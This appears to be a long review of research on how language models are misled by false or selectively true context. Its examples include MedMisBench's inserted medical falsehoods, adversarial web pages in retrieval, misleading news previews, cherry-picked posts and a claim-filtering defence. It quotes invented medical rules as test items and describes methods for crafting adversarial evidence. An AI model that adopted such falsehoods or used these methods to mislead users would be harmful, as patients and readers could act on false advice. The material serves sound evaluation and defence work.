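Unlike RAGStress, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) included invented rules and studies and varied who seemed to be making a claim. Models answered each medical question once as written and once with a false sentence added. Averaged over 11 model configurations, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the flip rate was 51.5%.

### Five kinds of claim, three apparent sources

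The test has 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing datasets. Most come from medical exams, but 2,197 are Chinese questions about stages of a patient's care, and 93 come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects.

For each question, a language model picked one kind of false claim that could plausibly support every wrong option, and rejected the question if no kind could. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then wrote one sentence for each option. The sentence for the right option is true, and each of the others is meant to be a false argument for its option. The table lists the five kinds of false claim, with shortened versions of the paper's examples.

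| Content type | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship or sequence inversion | Reverses a direction, an order or a cause | A sepsis protocol requires an antibiotic before the confirming scan |
| Threshold corruption | Moves or invents a numerical cutoff | The drug metoprolol is right for a heart attack whenever systolic blood pressure stays above 90 |
| Cue remapping | Gives a real symptom or sign the wrong meaning | Weakness and darkened skin point to a vitamin deficiency |
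| Spurious anchoring | Adds or exaggerates an irrelevant detail | A recent blister on the eyelid means that an eye problem is herpes |
| Exception poisoning | Invents an exemption or a reason to avoid a treatment | A mother's recent Tdap vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics |

Each sentence also has one of three provenance framings: neutral, patient or authority. A neutral sentence about the vaccination would state that the family is exempt without giving a source. The patient framing attributes the claim to a patient or relative, who is the father in the paper's version. The authority framing attributes it to a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital protocol.

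Suppose the right answer is to give the whole family antibiotics, and a model chooses it. The researchers then show the model the same question with the father's claim added. If it now chooses to withhold the antibiotics, its answer has flipped.

Invented thresholds and exceptions are fabrications. A reader can check a false cutoff against real guidelines, but a protocol from an unnamed hospital or a wholly invented article is as hard to disprove as the imaginary Halvorsen Committee. Spurious anchoring is closer to misleading framing, since the added detail may be true but is falsely presented as relevant.

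### Half the correct answers lost

The 11 configurations cover seven models, mostly from early 2026. Four of the models appear twice, at different levels of step-by-step reasoning. All figures are percentages. The last column shows results for a version in which the model saw the sentences for every option, including the true one.

| Model and reasoning level | Accuracy, nothing added | Accuracy, one false sentence | Flip rate, one false sentence | Flip rate, all sentences |
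|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9 | 47.8 | 39.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 70.3 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 75.6 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.1 | 32.6 | 61.7 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 83.5 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 71.0 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 77.6 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 19.2 |
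| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6 | 30.6 | 59.4 | 31.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7 | 22.2 | 65.1 | 52.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most medical knowledge but still lost nearly two-thirds of its correct answers, so knowledge again gave little protection. Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma, a version of Google's open Gemma model for medical use, was among the easiest models to mislead.

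Most flips went to the option that the false sentence supported. On average, 45.4% of correct answers changed to that option and 6.1% to another wrong one. The changes to another wrong option came largely from Qwen and MedGemma, where they made up 20 and 19 percentage points of the flip rate. Those two models may have changed many answers simply because the prompt was different. A control with a harmless added sentence would show how many, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one.

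Results also varied between repeated runs. In two side experiments, the researchers gave three models the same 600 questions with the same false sentences. Qwen's flip rate was 61.3% in one and 67.5% in the other, and Claude's was 35.0% and 39.0%. Differences of a few points between models in the table therefore mean little.

### Who seems to be speaking

Claims from patients misled models far less than the same kinds of claim from an authority or with no stated source. The table shows flip rates as percentages, with the three named models at their higher reasoning level.

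| Apparent source | Average of 11 configurations | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 65.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 84.6 |
| Authority | 69.5 | 47.1 | 49.6 | 94.1 |
| Patient | 18.5 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

The drop for patients is large and appears in every configuration. It also held when Zhou and colleagues rotated the neutral, authority and patient framings among the questions in the 600-question subset. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rates after the rotation were 82.8% for neutral claims, 87.8% for authority and 15.7% for patients, so the original pairing of questions and sources didn't produce the gap.

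The four-point advantage of authority over neutral statements is much less certain. It comes entirely from the four Gemini configurations, and the average difference across the other seven is almost zero. At medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 and Claude followed authority claims less often than neutral ones. The two framings also overlap. One printed "neutral" sentence begins by reporting what guidelines prefer, which most readers would take as an appeal to authority.

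Some of the models' apparent resistance to false claims from patients may just be correct reading, because attributing a claim changes what the sentence asserts. "The father says the family is exempt" can be true even if no such exemption exists, so a model can keep its answer without rejecting anything in the text. If the text says "the family is exempt", the model has to reject that statement to keep its answer.

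Omar, Sorin and colleagues also studied apparent sources, in a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026). Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system behind the study, describes three kinds of text in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?* The first was real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation, such as cold milk for a bleeding, inflamed oesophagus. The others were health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. The models had to judge whether the text contained false medical information, so the results are acceptance rates, not flip rates.

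The researchers asked about each text neutrally and then with ten kinds of bad argument attached. According to Science-Based Medicine, models accepted 32% of the false claims with neutral wording, 35% when a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and 34% when the prompt warned of dire consequences for ignoring the claim. Most of the other arguments lowered acceptance. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that telling the models that many people supported a claim cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

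This resembles the pattern in MedMisBench, where naming an authority added a few points at most and naming a weak source subtracted many. An unattributed medical statement seems to influence models nearly as much as one attributed to a doctor. The popularity result may have another explanation, though. "Many people support this" is a familiar sign of a bad argument, and a model already checking for errors may have treated the phrase as a sign of one.

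The kind of text made a larger difference than the added arguments. Under the neutral wording, models accepted 46.1% of false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Dennstädt and Science-Based Medicine attribute this gap to clinical style, and both describe the claims as the same or similar in the two settings. But according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, which describes the design more fully, two physicians inserted new recommendations into the notes, while the Reddit set consisted of 140 rumours already in circulation, including one about rectal garlic. Models have probably seen many such myths refuted in training, but are less likely to have seen refutations of invented advice about cold milk. Putting the same claims into both kinds of text would show how much the style matters.

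Models also differed widely. GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of the false claims overall, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports rates of up to 63.6% for other models. As in MedMisBench, several models with extra medical training did worse than general ones.

### Are invented exceptions really the worst?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that false rules are the most damaging content. The table gives average flip rates as percentages.

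| Content type | Questions | One false sentence | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception poisoning | 2,191 | 64.1 | 23.8 |
| Threshold corruption | 1,342 | 60.9 | 23.4 |
| Relationship or sequence inversion | 1,772 | 53.4 | 17.1 |
| Cue remapping | 4,513 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| Spurious anchoring | 1,114 | 20.9 | 8.4 |

Spurious anchoring had the lowest rate in all 11 configurations. The order among the types with the highest rates was less stable, and thresholds did slightly more damage than exceptions for Claude at both reasoning levels.

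This ranking is hard to interpret because each question received only the content type chosen to suit it. Exceptions went to questions about treatment, thresholds to questions with measurements, and anchors to longer case descriptions. Treatment questions might be easier to sway with any kind of false claim, because one contraindication can overturn a treatment decision, while a diagnosis usually rests on several findings. The table can't separate that possibility from the effect of exceptions.

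The mix of datasets explains very little of the gap between 20.9% and 64.1%. Flip rates did vary across the five datasets, from 46.4% for questions from MedQA, an exam dataset, to 74.9% for those from Humanity's Last Exam, and more than half of the anchors went to MedQA questions. But if every content type had matched the average for the datasets it appeared in, the published figures imply that flip rates would run only from about 50% for anchors to 53% for inversions. Differences between questions in the same dataset could still explain more of the gap.

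The apparent source might also explain some of the anchors' low flip rate. According to the paper's main text, the researchers chose the source after the content type, but the printed prompt for choosing the content type already includes the source. The final counts are 3,963 authority, 3,537 patient and 3,432 neutral questions, which is more uneven than random draws with equal chances would normally give. If the filter tended to pair anchors with patients, some of the low flip rate would be due to the patient framing. The released data label each question with its content type and source, so anyone can check by counting the pairs.

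Some sentences also fit their labels poorly. In the printed example of a patient's false threshold, the patient blames low blood pressure on abnormal arteries and demands a procedure, but gives no number. Such cases were probably uncommon, since clinicians judged that 94.4% of a reviewed sample matched the intended type and target.

A fairer test would use questions that suit several types, with a sentence of each type for the same wrong option and the source kept the same. I expect most of the gap between anchors and false rules would remain, because a rule, unlike an irrelevant detail, is an instruction the model can follow. The order of the other four types is much less certain.

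Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used the same questions for different kinds of false text, but they varied how the whole document was made, not the kind of rule it contained. Of their 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 concern COVID-19 and 27 concern other health topics, such as duct tape for warts. The models received one document at a time, and another language model judged which side each answer took. The table gives the percentage of answers on the correct side when the question was worded neutrally.

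| Document shown | Other health topics: GPT-4.1 | Other health topics: GPT-5 | COVID-19: GPT-4.1 | COVID-19: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful web page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful web page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9 | 57.7 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpful page with its claims reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
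| False page modelled on harmful pages about other questions | 20.5 | 25.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| False page modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1 | 6.5 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| False page written from scratch | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

Pages written from scratch did the most damage in every column, and the four other models in the study showed the same pattern. Reversing the claims in a good page did much less damage. This agrees with the earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that models follow a fully written false passage more readily than an edited true one. The reason is unclear from these results, since the two kinds of page may also differ in length and in how much true advice they contain.

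Oddly, on the other health topics, real harmful pages misled both models more than a language model's rewrites of such pages did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were 175 real harmful pages and 229 of each generated kind, so some questions counted more heavily in one average than in the other. Comparisons among the six generated kinds don't have this problem.

Models resisted false pages about COVID-19 much better. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more thoroughly against pandemic misinformation. Heavy coverage of the same claims in ordinary training text could also explain the resistance. Each set has so few questions that a handful of topics could account for part of the difference.

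### When true support is also present

In MedMisBench, showing the sentences for all the options cut the average flip rate from 51.5% to 18.7% and brought accuracy back to 70.5%, almost as high as with no sentences added. Models still abandoned nearly a fifth of their correct answers, but the true sentence helped them with questions they had previously got wrong, which offset most of the loss. On the 93 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, average accuracy rose from 21.3% to 35.1%.

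This version adds a true sentence and false sentences for all the other wrong options, so no single wrong answer has more support than the right one. Either addition could lower the flip rate. Showing the model one true sentence and one false one would separate their effects.

The study of web pages comes closer to that test, and its results are less reassuring. When the user's wording already leaned towards the right answer, GPT-4.1 took the correct side on 92.5% of the other health topics with no document, and on 1.7% with a false page written from scratch. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second, recovering less than half of the lost accuracy. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when eight of ten passages were helpful, but fell to 4.35% when eight of ten came from the false pages written from scratch.

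Even without documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same topics fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the question presupposed the wrong answer. For treatments that don't work, these questions opened with "My doctor told me" and asked how the treatment works. The drop amounts to six of 27 questions, so its size is uncertain.

### More reasoning, a warning and a web search

In MedMisBench, extra reasoning lowered the flip rate by about three points for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but raised it by about three points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite's rate rose only for neutral and authority claims and stayed at about 14% for patients' claims. The model may have used the extra steps to work out what followed from the false rule instead of to check whether the rule was real.

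Exam-takers are expected to accept the facts in a question, so a model that applies an added rule may reasonably be treating it as one of those facts. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar explanation by warning three models that the added context might be false and telling them to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted medical knowledge. Flip rates fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen. The warning probably helped, since these falls are larger than the variation between repeated runs. But most of the flips remained, and trust in the question can't easily explain them.

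Web search had a bigger effect in a much smaller test. The researchers let two Gemini models search for and open web pages while answering the 93 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1%, and Flash-Lite's from 78.3% to 40.7%. The models answered few questions correctly, so these rates are based on small counts. Pro flipped 22 of 27 correct answers without search and five of 31 with it. The original questions are also public, so a search might have turned up a published answer. Even so, looking for outside evidence seems more promising than a warning, at least for models that can judge what they find.

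### What clinicians made of the questions and answers

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries reviewed 89 of the altered questions, along with answers from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They judged that the original answer was still the best in 84.3% of cases, that the added claim could plausibly come up in practice in 80.9%, and that it was clearly false in 73.0%. So in roughly one case in six, a model that changed its answer may have had a defensible reason. The printed examples include a protocol that treats fever, flank pain and blood in the urine as a kidney infection, which is often what they indicate.

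The panel also rated the harm that could follow if someone acted on a model's answer. In 34 of the 89 cases (38.2%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false claim and could have caused serious harm. The sample leaned heavily towards wrong answers, so this isn't the rate for answers in general. At least 75 of the 89 answers (84%) were wrong, compared with about 57% for the same three configurations in the full test.

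Raters also disagreed about severity. Where two people had rated a case, the 38.2% figure used the more severe rating. The figure fell to 20.2% when both had to place the answer in the worst category. It rose to 44.6% when Zhou and colleagues counted only claims that the panel considered clearly false, so doubtful questions did not inflate the result.

Invented exceptions again looked dangerous. Their odds of producing a worst-case answer were an estimated 2.4 times those of remapped cues (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), after adjusting for the model, the apparent source and how clear the falsehood was. Authority claims had only about a third of the odds of neutral ones, even though they had produced slightly more flips in the full test.

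## True statements that mislead by what they leave out

A passage can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. This differs from MedMisBench, where each false sentence contains something a doctor could dispute, such as a rule or an exemption that doesn't exist. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) describes a post with accurate figures showing that poverty in the United States fell under Donald Trump and rose under Joe Biden. A reader would probably conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it. But the post included little about the pandemic, temporary relief programmes or the choice of poverty measure, all of which affect the comparison. Someone who checks the figures will find no error, and needs the missing context to see the problem.

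*Beware of deception* (2023) calls such a statement a half-truth when the omission is intentional. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a 2023 e-census. The claim omits that the government will provide the gadgets, so people might think they have to buy one.

Half-truths seem to be about as common as fabrications among the claims that fact-checkers examine. Yi's dataset has 2,216 fact-checked messages from 2019 to 2025, many of them by American politicians. Of the messages whose method of misleading was identified, 17.6% relied mainly on omission or selective presentation and 16.1% on fabricated or altered content. RAGuard's misleading posts probably include half-truths too, but its labels don't separate them from lies.

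### What a detector has to work out

To catch a misleading omission, a detector has to find the missing context, then infer and compare what a reader would conclude with and without it. For the shortened relvadine passage, it would have to find the full trial report, infer that a 70-year-old patient reading only the passage would expect the drug to help, and identify from the report that the whole benefit came from younger patients.

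Current models are good at inferring what a reader would conclude from a claim. Yi gave five models each claim with its speaker, date and setting, but not the fact-check or its evidence. The models had to write what a reader would probably conclude and choose how the claim misled, if it did. The conclusions Claude Fable 5 wrote fully matched the reference 97% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol's matched 91% of the time.

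Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol were much worse at recognising omission, with F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Both did better on exaggeration, at 0.65 and 0.59. This is expected, because exaggerated claims often sound exaggerated, but the models' input didn't include the omitted facts. The high scores for the reader's conclusion may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reference answers before people checked them. But Claude matched those answers even more often, so the high scores aren't just the result of GPT-5.6 Sol matching its own drafts.

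### News previews and the articles behind them

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, studied news previews, the headline and photograph that people see on social media before they open an article. This avoided the problem of finding the missing context, because the article supplies whatever the preview left out.

To label the previews, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write what a reader would understand from the headline and photograph alone. The model then read the article, wrote what an informed reader would understand, and compared the two. It labelled a preview misleading if the article would overturn the reader's view of what had happened, who was responsible or how serious it was, but not if the article mainly added detail.

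One headline reported that members of the Turkish military were standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. It left out that, according to the article, part of the military had just tried to overthrow the government, so a reader might picture the soldiers keeping order for it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same previews independently, and Li and colleagues kept only those the two models agreed on. The final dataset has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, with 1,000 set aside for testing. The next table gives results for nine existing models and for OMGuard, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B the researchers trained for this task. Every model could read the full article. A false alarm is a sound preview that a model called misleading.

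| Model | Step-by-step reasoning? | Misleading previews caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | No | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | No | 34% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 42% | 5% |
| Llama3-VL-11B | No | 43% | 42% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | No | 58% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Yes | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Yes | 76% | 19% |
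| OMGuard | Trained for the task | 88% | 16% |

Most of the small ordinary models missed more than half of the misleading previews, even when given the missing context. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models catch more but raise more false alarms, because they treat harmless differences between preview and article as deceptive. The smaller Qwen model fits that description, but the larger one's reasoning version caught exactly the same share of misleading previews as its ordinary version and raised almost five times as many false alarms.

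False alarms would matter even more outside the test, where probably fewer than half of previews are misleading. If a newsroom checked 1,000 previews and 100 were misleading, both large Qwen models would catch 76 of the misleading ones. The ordinary version would also flag 36 sound previews and the reasoning version 171, so more than two-thirds of the reasoning version's warnings would be wrong.

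OMGuard's training included both readings of each preview and an explanation of the label. A version trained only on the labels caught 75% of misleading previews, with 7% false alarms. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86% for OMGuard and 84% for the labels-only version, so the explanations mostly made the model more likely to flag previews as misleading.

The researchers also tried to repair misleading previews by rewriting the headline with at most three extra words. GPT-5, which wrote the reference versions, removed the misleading impression from 78% of the 500 misleading test previews when it could change the style freely, and from 54% when it had to stay close to the original.

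Li and colleagues then tested other models on the 265 previews that GPT-5 had repaired both ways, a selection that made the task easier. Rewriting is evidently easy once someone has identified the omission. When they could change the style freely and had a correct explanation of what was missing, four models without special training repaired 86% on average. They repaired 41% when they had to detect and explain the problem themselves. OMGuard repaired 95% with the correct explanation and 75% without it. Saying only that the preview was misleading helped little, with a success rate of 17%.

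Some previews needed a different photograph. Free rewriting worked for 88% of previews where the headline was the main problem, but only 46% of those where the picture was. The same automatic process that labelled the previews also judged the repairs, though people agreed with its judgement on 95% of a sample of 100.

### Finding the missing context in other news

A post on social media doesn't always link to a full account of the event. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, therefore look for the missing context in other news from the same few days. Their system, OmiGraph, represents the post and related articles as a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. It works as follows:

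1. The system collects news articles from the days before the post, for example the previous three, and keeps those closest to it in topic.
2. It splits the post and the articles into sentence-sized segments, each of which becomes a point in the graph.
3. It links segments from the same text, using a small neural network to represent how they relate.
4. For each pairing of a segment from the post with one from an article, a language model decides whether the post omits the article's information and suggests why. One suggested reason is "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". The system converts this reason into numbers and attaches them to the link.
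5. The system passes information along the links, so that the representation of each segment in the post also reflects what the related articles contain. A central point connected to every segment collects information from the whole graph.
6. It averages the representations of the post's segments, combines the result with the output of an ordinary misinformation detector, and estimates the probability that the post is misinformation.

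This graph can contain a fact that all the supplied passages left out, unlike a graph built only from the claims in those passages. But another outlet must have reported the fact before the post appeared.

Wang and colleagues tested OmiGraph on English posts from Twitter and fact-checking sites and Chinese posts from the social network Weibo. They added it to five detectors that use only a post's text. The scores are macro F1 multiplied by 100.

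| Text-only detector | English, alone | English, with OmiGraph | Chinese, alone | Chinese, with OmiGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model trained for the task | 71.1 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 84.1 |
| DualEmo, which uses emotional cues | 71.9 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| MSynFD, which uses sentence structure | 73.2 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| A large language model asked for a verdict | 55.6 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 83.4 |
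| PCoT, which prompts a model to look for persuasion | 65.1 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

The first three detectors gained about three to four points in English and four to six in Chinese. The large language model's 17-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because OmiGraph adds a component trained on this task. Even with OmiGraph, the language model scored below BERT with OmiGraph. Four detectors that already used outside information also improved, by about two to eight points in English, so access to other sources doesn't explain the whole benefit.

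These scores measure how well a system separates false news from real news, not how well it finds omissions. In the paper's main example, a post alleges that Chicago officials adopted a policy of protecting "criminal aliens" who prey on residents. OmiGraph found an article in which the mayor defended the city's position, and it listed this as an omission. The article is useful context, but a fact-checker could also dispute the post's claim directly.

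In one variant of the system, a language model made up the probable missing information instead of the system retrieving news. With BERT on the English posts, two versions of this variant scored 73.4 and 74.2, compared with 71.1 for BERT alone and 75.3 for the full system. More than half of the improvement therefore remained without any real context. A model can't learn from its own guesses what a particular post concealed, so much of the gain probably comes from the language model's general impression of the post.

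### Deleting evidence compared with editing it

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) directly compared missing evidence with altered evidence. It used 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-checking article from which GPT-4o-mini had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, classified each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence.

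Shah damaged the articles in four ways, each at severity levels of 40% and 70%. The methods were deleting sentences at random, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, editing important details in the sentences most similar to the claim, and replacing sentences with unrelated ones in the same language.

Editing did far more harm than deletion. With complete English evidence, Llama scored 80.0%. Deleting the most relevant sentences at the 40% level reduced this to 55.8%, while editing such sentences at the same level reduced it to 22.1%. These scores imply that between 30% and 55% of Llama's initially correct answers became wrong after deletion, and between 72% and 97% after editing, so editing flipped more answers regardless of which individual claims were affected. At the 70% level, editing reduced accuracy to 16.8%.

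The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because almost all the English claims are false and Shah counted only "refuted" as correct. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore come from sensible answers of "not enough evidence". The test also deletes the sentences closest to the claim, whereas someone writing a half-truth would keep the sentences that favour a particular conclusion and drop the rest. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how models handle missing information than of how they handle misleading omission.

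In the German results, random deletion at the 40% level cut Llama's score from 70.5% to 49.5%, but replacement cut it only to 66.8%, even though replacement also removes the original sentences. If the new sentences came from other fact-checks, their debunking tone may have given away the right answer. The German scores are also less reliable than the English ones. A score of 70.5% means 134 of the 190 German claims, but only 109 are labelled "refuted", so the scores may include "refuted" answers to claims with other labels.

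Llama was much weaker in the other languages even with complete evidence, scoring 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian. Translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.2% and 50.5%. Weakness in a language can thus lower accuracy as much as badly damaged evidence does.

### True posts that suggest a rumour

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests selective evidence more directly, using 1,090 rumours from six real events, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. For each rumour, the models read a series of posts that matched the source records but were selected and ordered to suggest the rumour. In one case, the posts reported that people were visible inside the café and that someone had counted 13 people. The model concluded that there were 13 hostages, though the posts didn't establish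 that everyone counted was a hostage.

When asked whether the posts supported the rumour, 12 of the 14 models answered yes more than 65% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Further review barely helped. Majority votes among five copies of a model still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the model group. The copies had all been given the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. A separate model given the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%.

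Some posts supplied part of the inference themselves. One rumour was that the gunman in a 2014 shooting in Ottawa was a convert to Islam, and the printed excerpt mentions reports of a conversion. A model that accepts this rumour has relied more on a report than on its own inference. Some of the 1,090 rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, so accepting one doesn't always mean believing something false.

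Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. When the posts strongly promote the claim but none establishes it, the monitor warns the model, which may then answer "uncertain". The monitor improved accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models and two versions of the test.

However, 158 of the 238 claims in that test were rumours, so a system that rejected every claim would score 66%. With the monitor, the models scored between 68% and 77% when the names were fictional, and each scored lower with the real names. The monitor may have helped mainly by making models reject more claims of every kind. It found direct support in only 39% of the feeds about true claims, partly because it can't recognise when several posts together establish a conclusion.

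Models can also reach a one-sided verdict when no evidence is left out. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) used 150 claims labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" in AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. One is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods.

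Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received evidence for both sides of a claim and detailed instructions to use the "conflicting" label in such cases. They still labeled the claim supported or refuted 21% to 48% of the time. With a neutral prompt that only named the possible labels, they did so 59% to 64% of the time.

The models' failure to notice the conflict explains only part of this. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence had two sides, two of the models answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict. The four models also gave definite verdicts at broadly similar rates when the evidence was insufficient, so they may just be biased against withholding a verdict. A detector that supplies the missing context would not correct that bias.

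### Misleading words around a correct number

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used a bushfire experiment to test whether misleading wording does harm when the number beside it is right. The experiment concerns training data rather than passages supplied with a question, so its results can't be compared directly with the others in this section.

In January 2020, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists during the bushfires in New South Wales. Police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

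To separate the two errors, Tian and Rizoiu wrote training passages that paired each number with each description. They trained a small Qwen model on each combination three times and asked each trained model four questions about the fires. (The model is named as Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text but as Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) The table shows how many of the 12 answers for each combination stated that people had been arrested for arson.

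| Number in the training passages | Passages mention alleged offences and charges | Passages mention arrests for arson |
|---|---|---|
| 24, the correct number | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 183, the inflated number | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The model learned the arrest story from the wording alone, and correcting the number made almost no difference. The inflated number had its own effect, since 183 appeared in five of the 12 answers with either wording. Searching only for the wrong number would have missed every answer in the upper right cell of the table.

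The passages in that cell changed "charged" to "arrested" as well as dropping "alleged", so omission was not the only change. But people who face charges have often been arrested, so the main loss is probably the reminder that nobody had proved their guilt. Twelve answers about one story are also too few to estimate how often such wording would have this effect.

Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal categories in the prompt for models trained on the original false posts. None of the 12 answers then mentioned arson arrests, though three gave the wrong number of charges.

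### Every text leaves something out

One objection to all this work is that calling an omission misleading depends on someone's judgement of what a reader needed to know. Every text leaves something out, and headlines and summaries are meant to. Wang and colleagues found omissions in real news as well as false news. False stories more often lacked comparative figures or other people's views, while real ones more often simplified complex issues. These differences in frequency don't show whether a given story is misleading.

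Comparing the two conclusions is only a partial answer. It excludes missing details that wouldn't change the reader's view, but someone must still decide how large a change counts, and the result depends on what the reader already knows. Two of the three people who reviewed the Taksim Square preview thought it suggested routine security and called it misleading. The third disagreed, having immediately connected the soldiers with the coup attempt. Both judgements are reasonable for the reader each person had in mind.

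Agreement in that study was high overall, with Li and colleagues reporting a kappa of 0.81 for the misleading label, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two features of the method probably raised agreement. The researchers had already dropped the previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed, about 16% of those labelled, which were probably the hardest cases. The reviewers also saw the model's verdict and reasons before deciding whether they agreed, which could have drawn them towards the same answer.

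There is less evidence that the labels in other datasets are reliable. AVeriTeC's annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 across all four verdicts, but Xu points out that nobody has published a figure for the class that includes cherry-picking. Yi had people check and correct a model's proposed labels, but still describes judgements about what a reader is likely to conclude as partly subjective.

So the clear cases are probably sound, but scores on borderline ones partly measure whether a model assumes the same typical reader as the annotators. Specifying the reader would remove some of the doubt, because the shortened relvadine passage would badly mislead a 70-year-old about the drug's benefit, while a 40-year-old could still reach roughly the right conclusion. A better dataset would state who is reading and why, collect several judgements from people who have not seen a model's answer, and publish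 how those judgements were split.

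## Filters that compare passages with one another

OmiGraph looks for missing context in other news coverage. A simpler kind of filter works mainly with the passages the retriever has found. It keeps statements that several passages support and removes those that other passages contradict. The defence Eletter and colleagues built for MIRAGE is a detailed example. They expected true claims to recur across independent sources and false ones to contradict each other. This assumption is reasonable for an error such as a wrong date, but a true statement that leaves something out may not contradict any other passage.

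### From passages to an answer

The defence needs no training and works with any language model. It has seven steps:

1. It splits the 20 retrieved passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim. The claim inherits its passage's web domain and retrieval score, which measures how well the passage matches the question. The best match gets a score of 1.
2. It pairs sentences from different passages that share enough words. It divides the number of distinct words they share by the number in whichever sentence has fewer, and keeps the pair if the result is at least 0.62.
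3. An NLI model estimates the probability of entailment, p(e), and of contradiction, p(c), for each pair. The support weight is max(0, 2p(e) − 1) and the contradiction weight is p(c). The larger weight decides which kind of link the pair gets, and neutral pairs get none.
4. For up to eight claims, it searches for counter-evidence by adding words such as "myth", "false" and "retraction" to the claim. If a result contradicts the claim, the claim gets a penalty.
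5. It gives each claim a score, s = log(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r. Here n is the number of supporting claims, t is the trust assigned to the source and r is the retrieval score.
6. It prunes the claims. It adds up the scores of all the claims and the support weights between them, and subtracts the contradiction weights. It then removes claims one by one as long as each removal raises the total.
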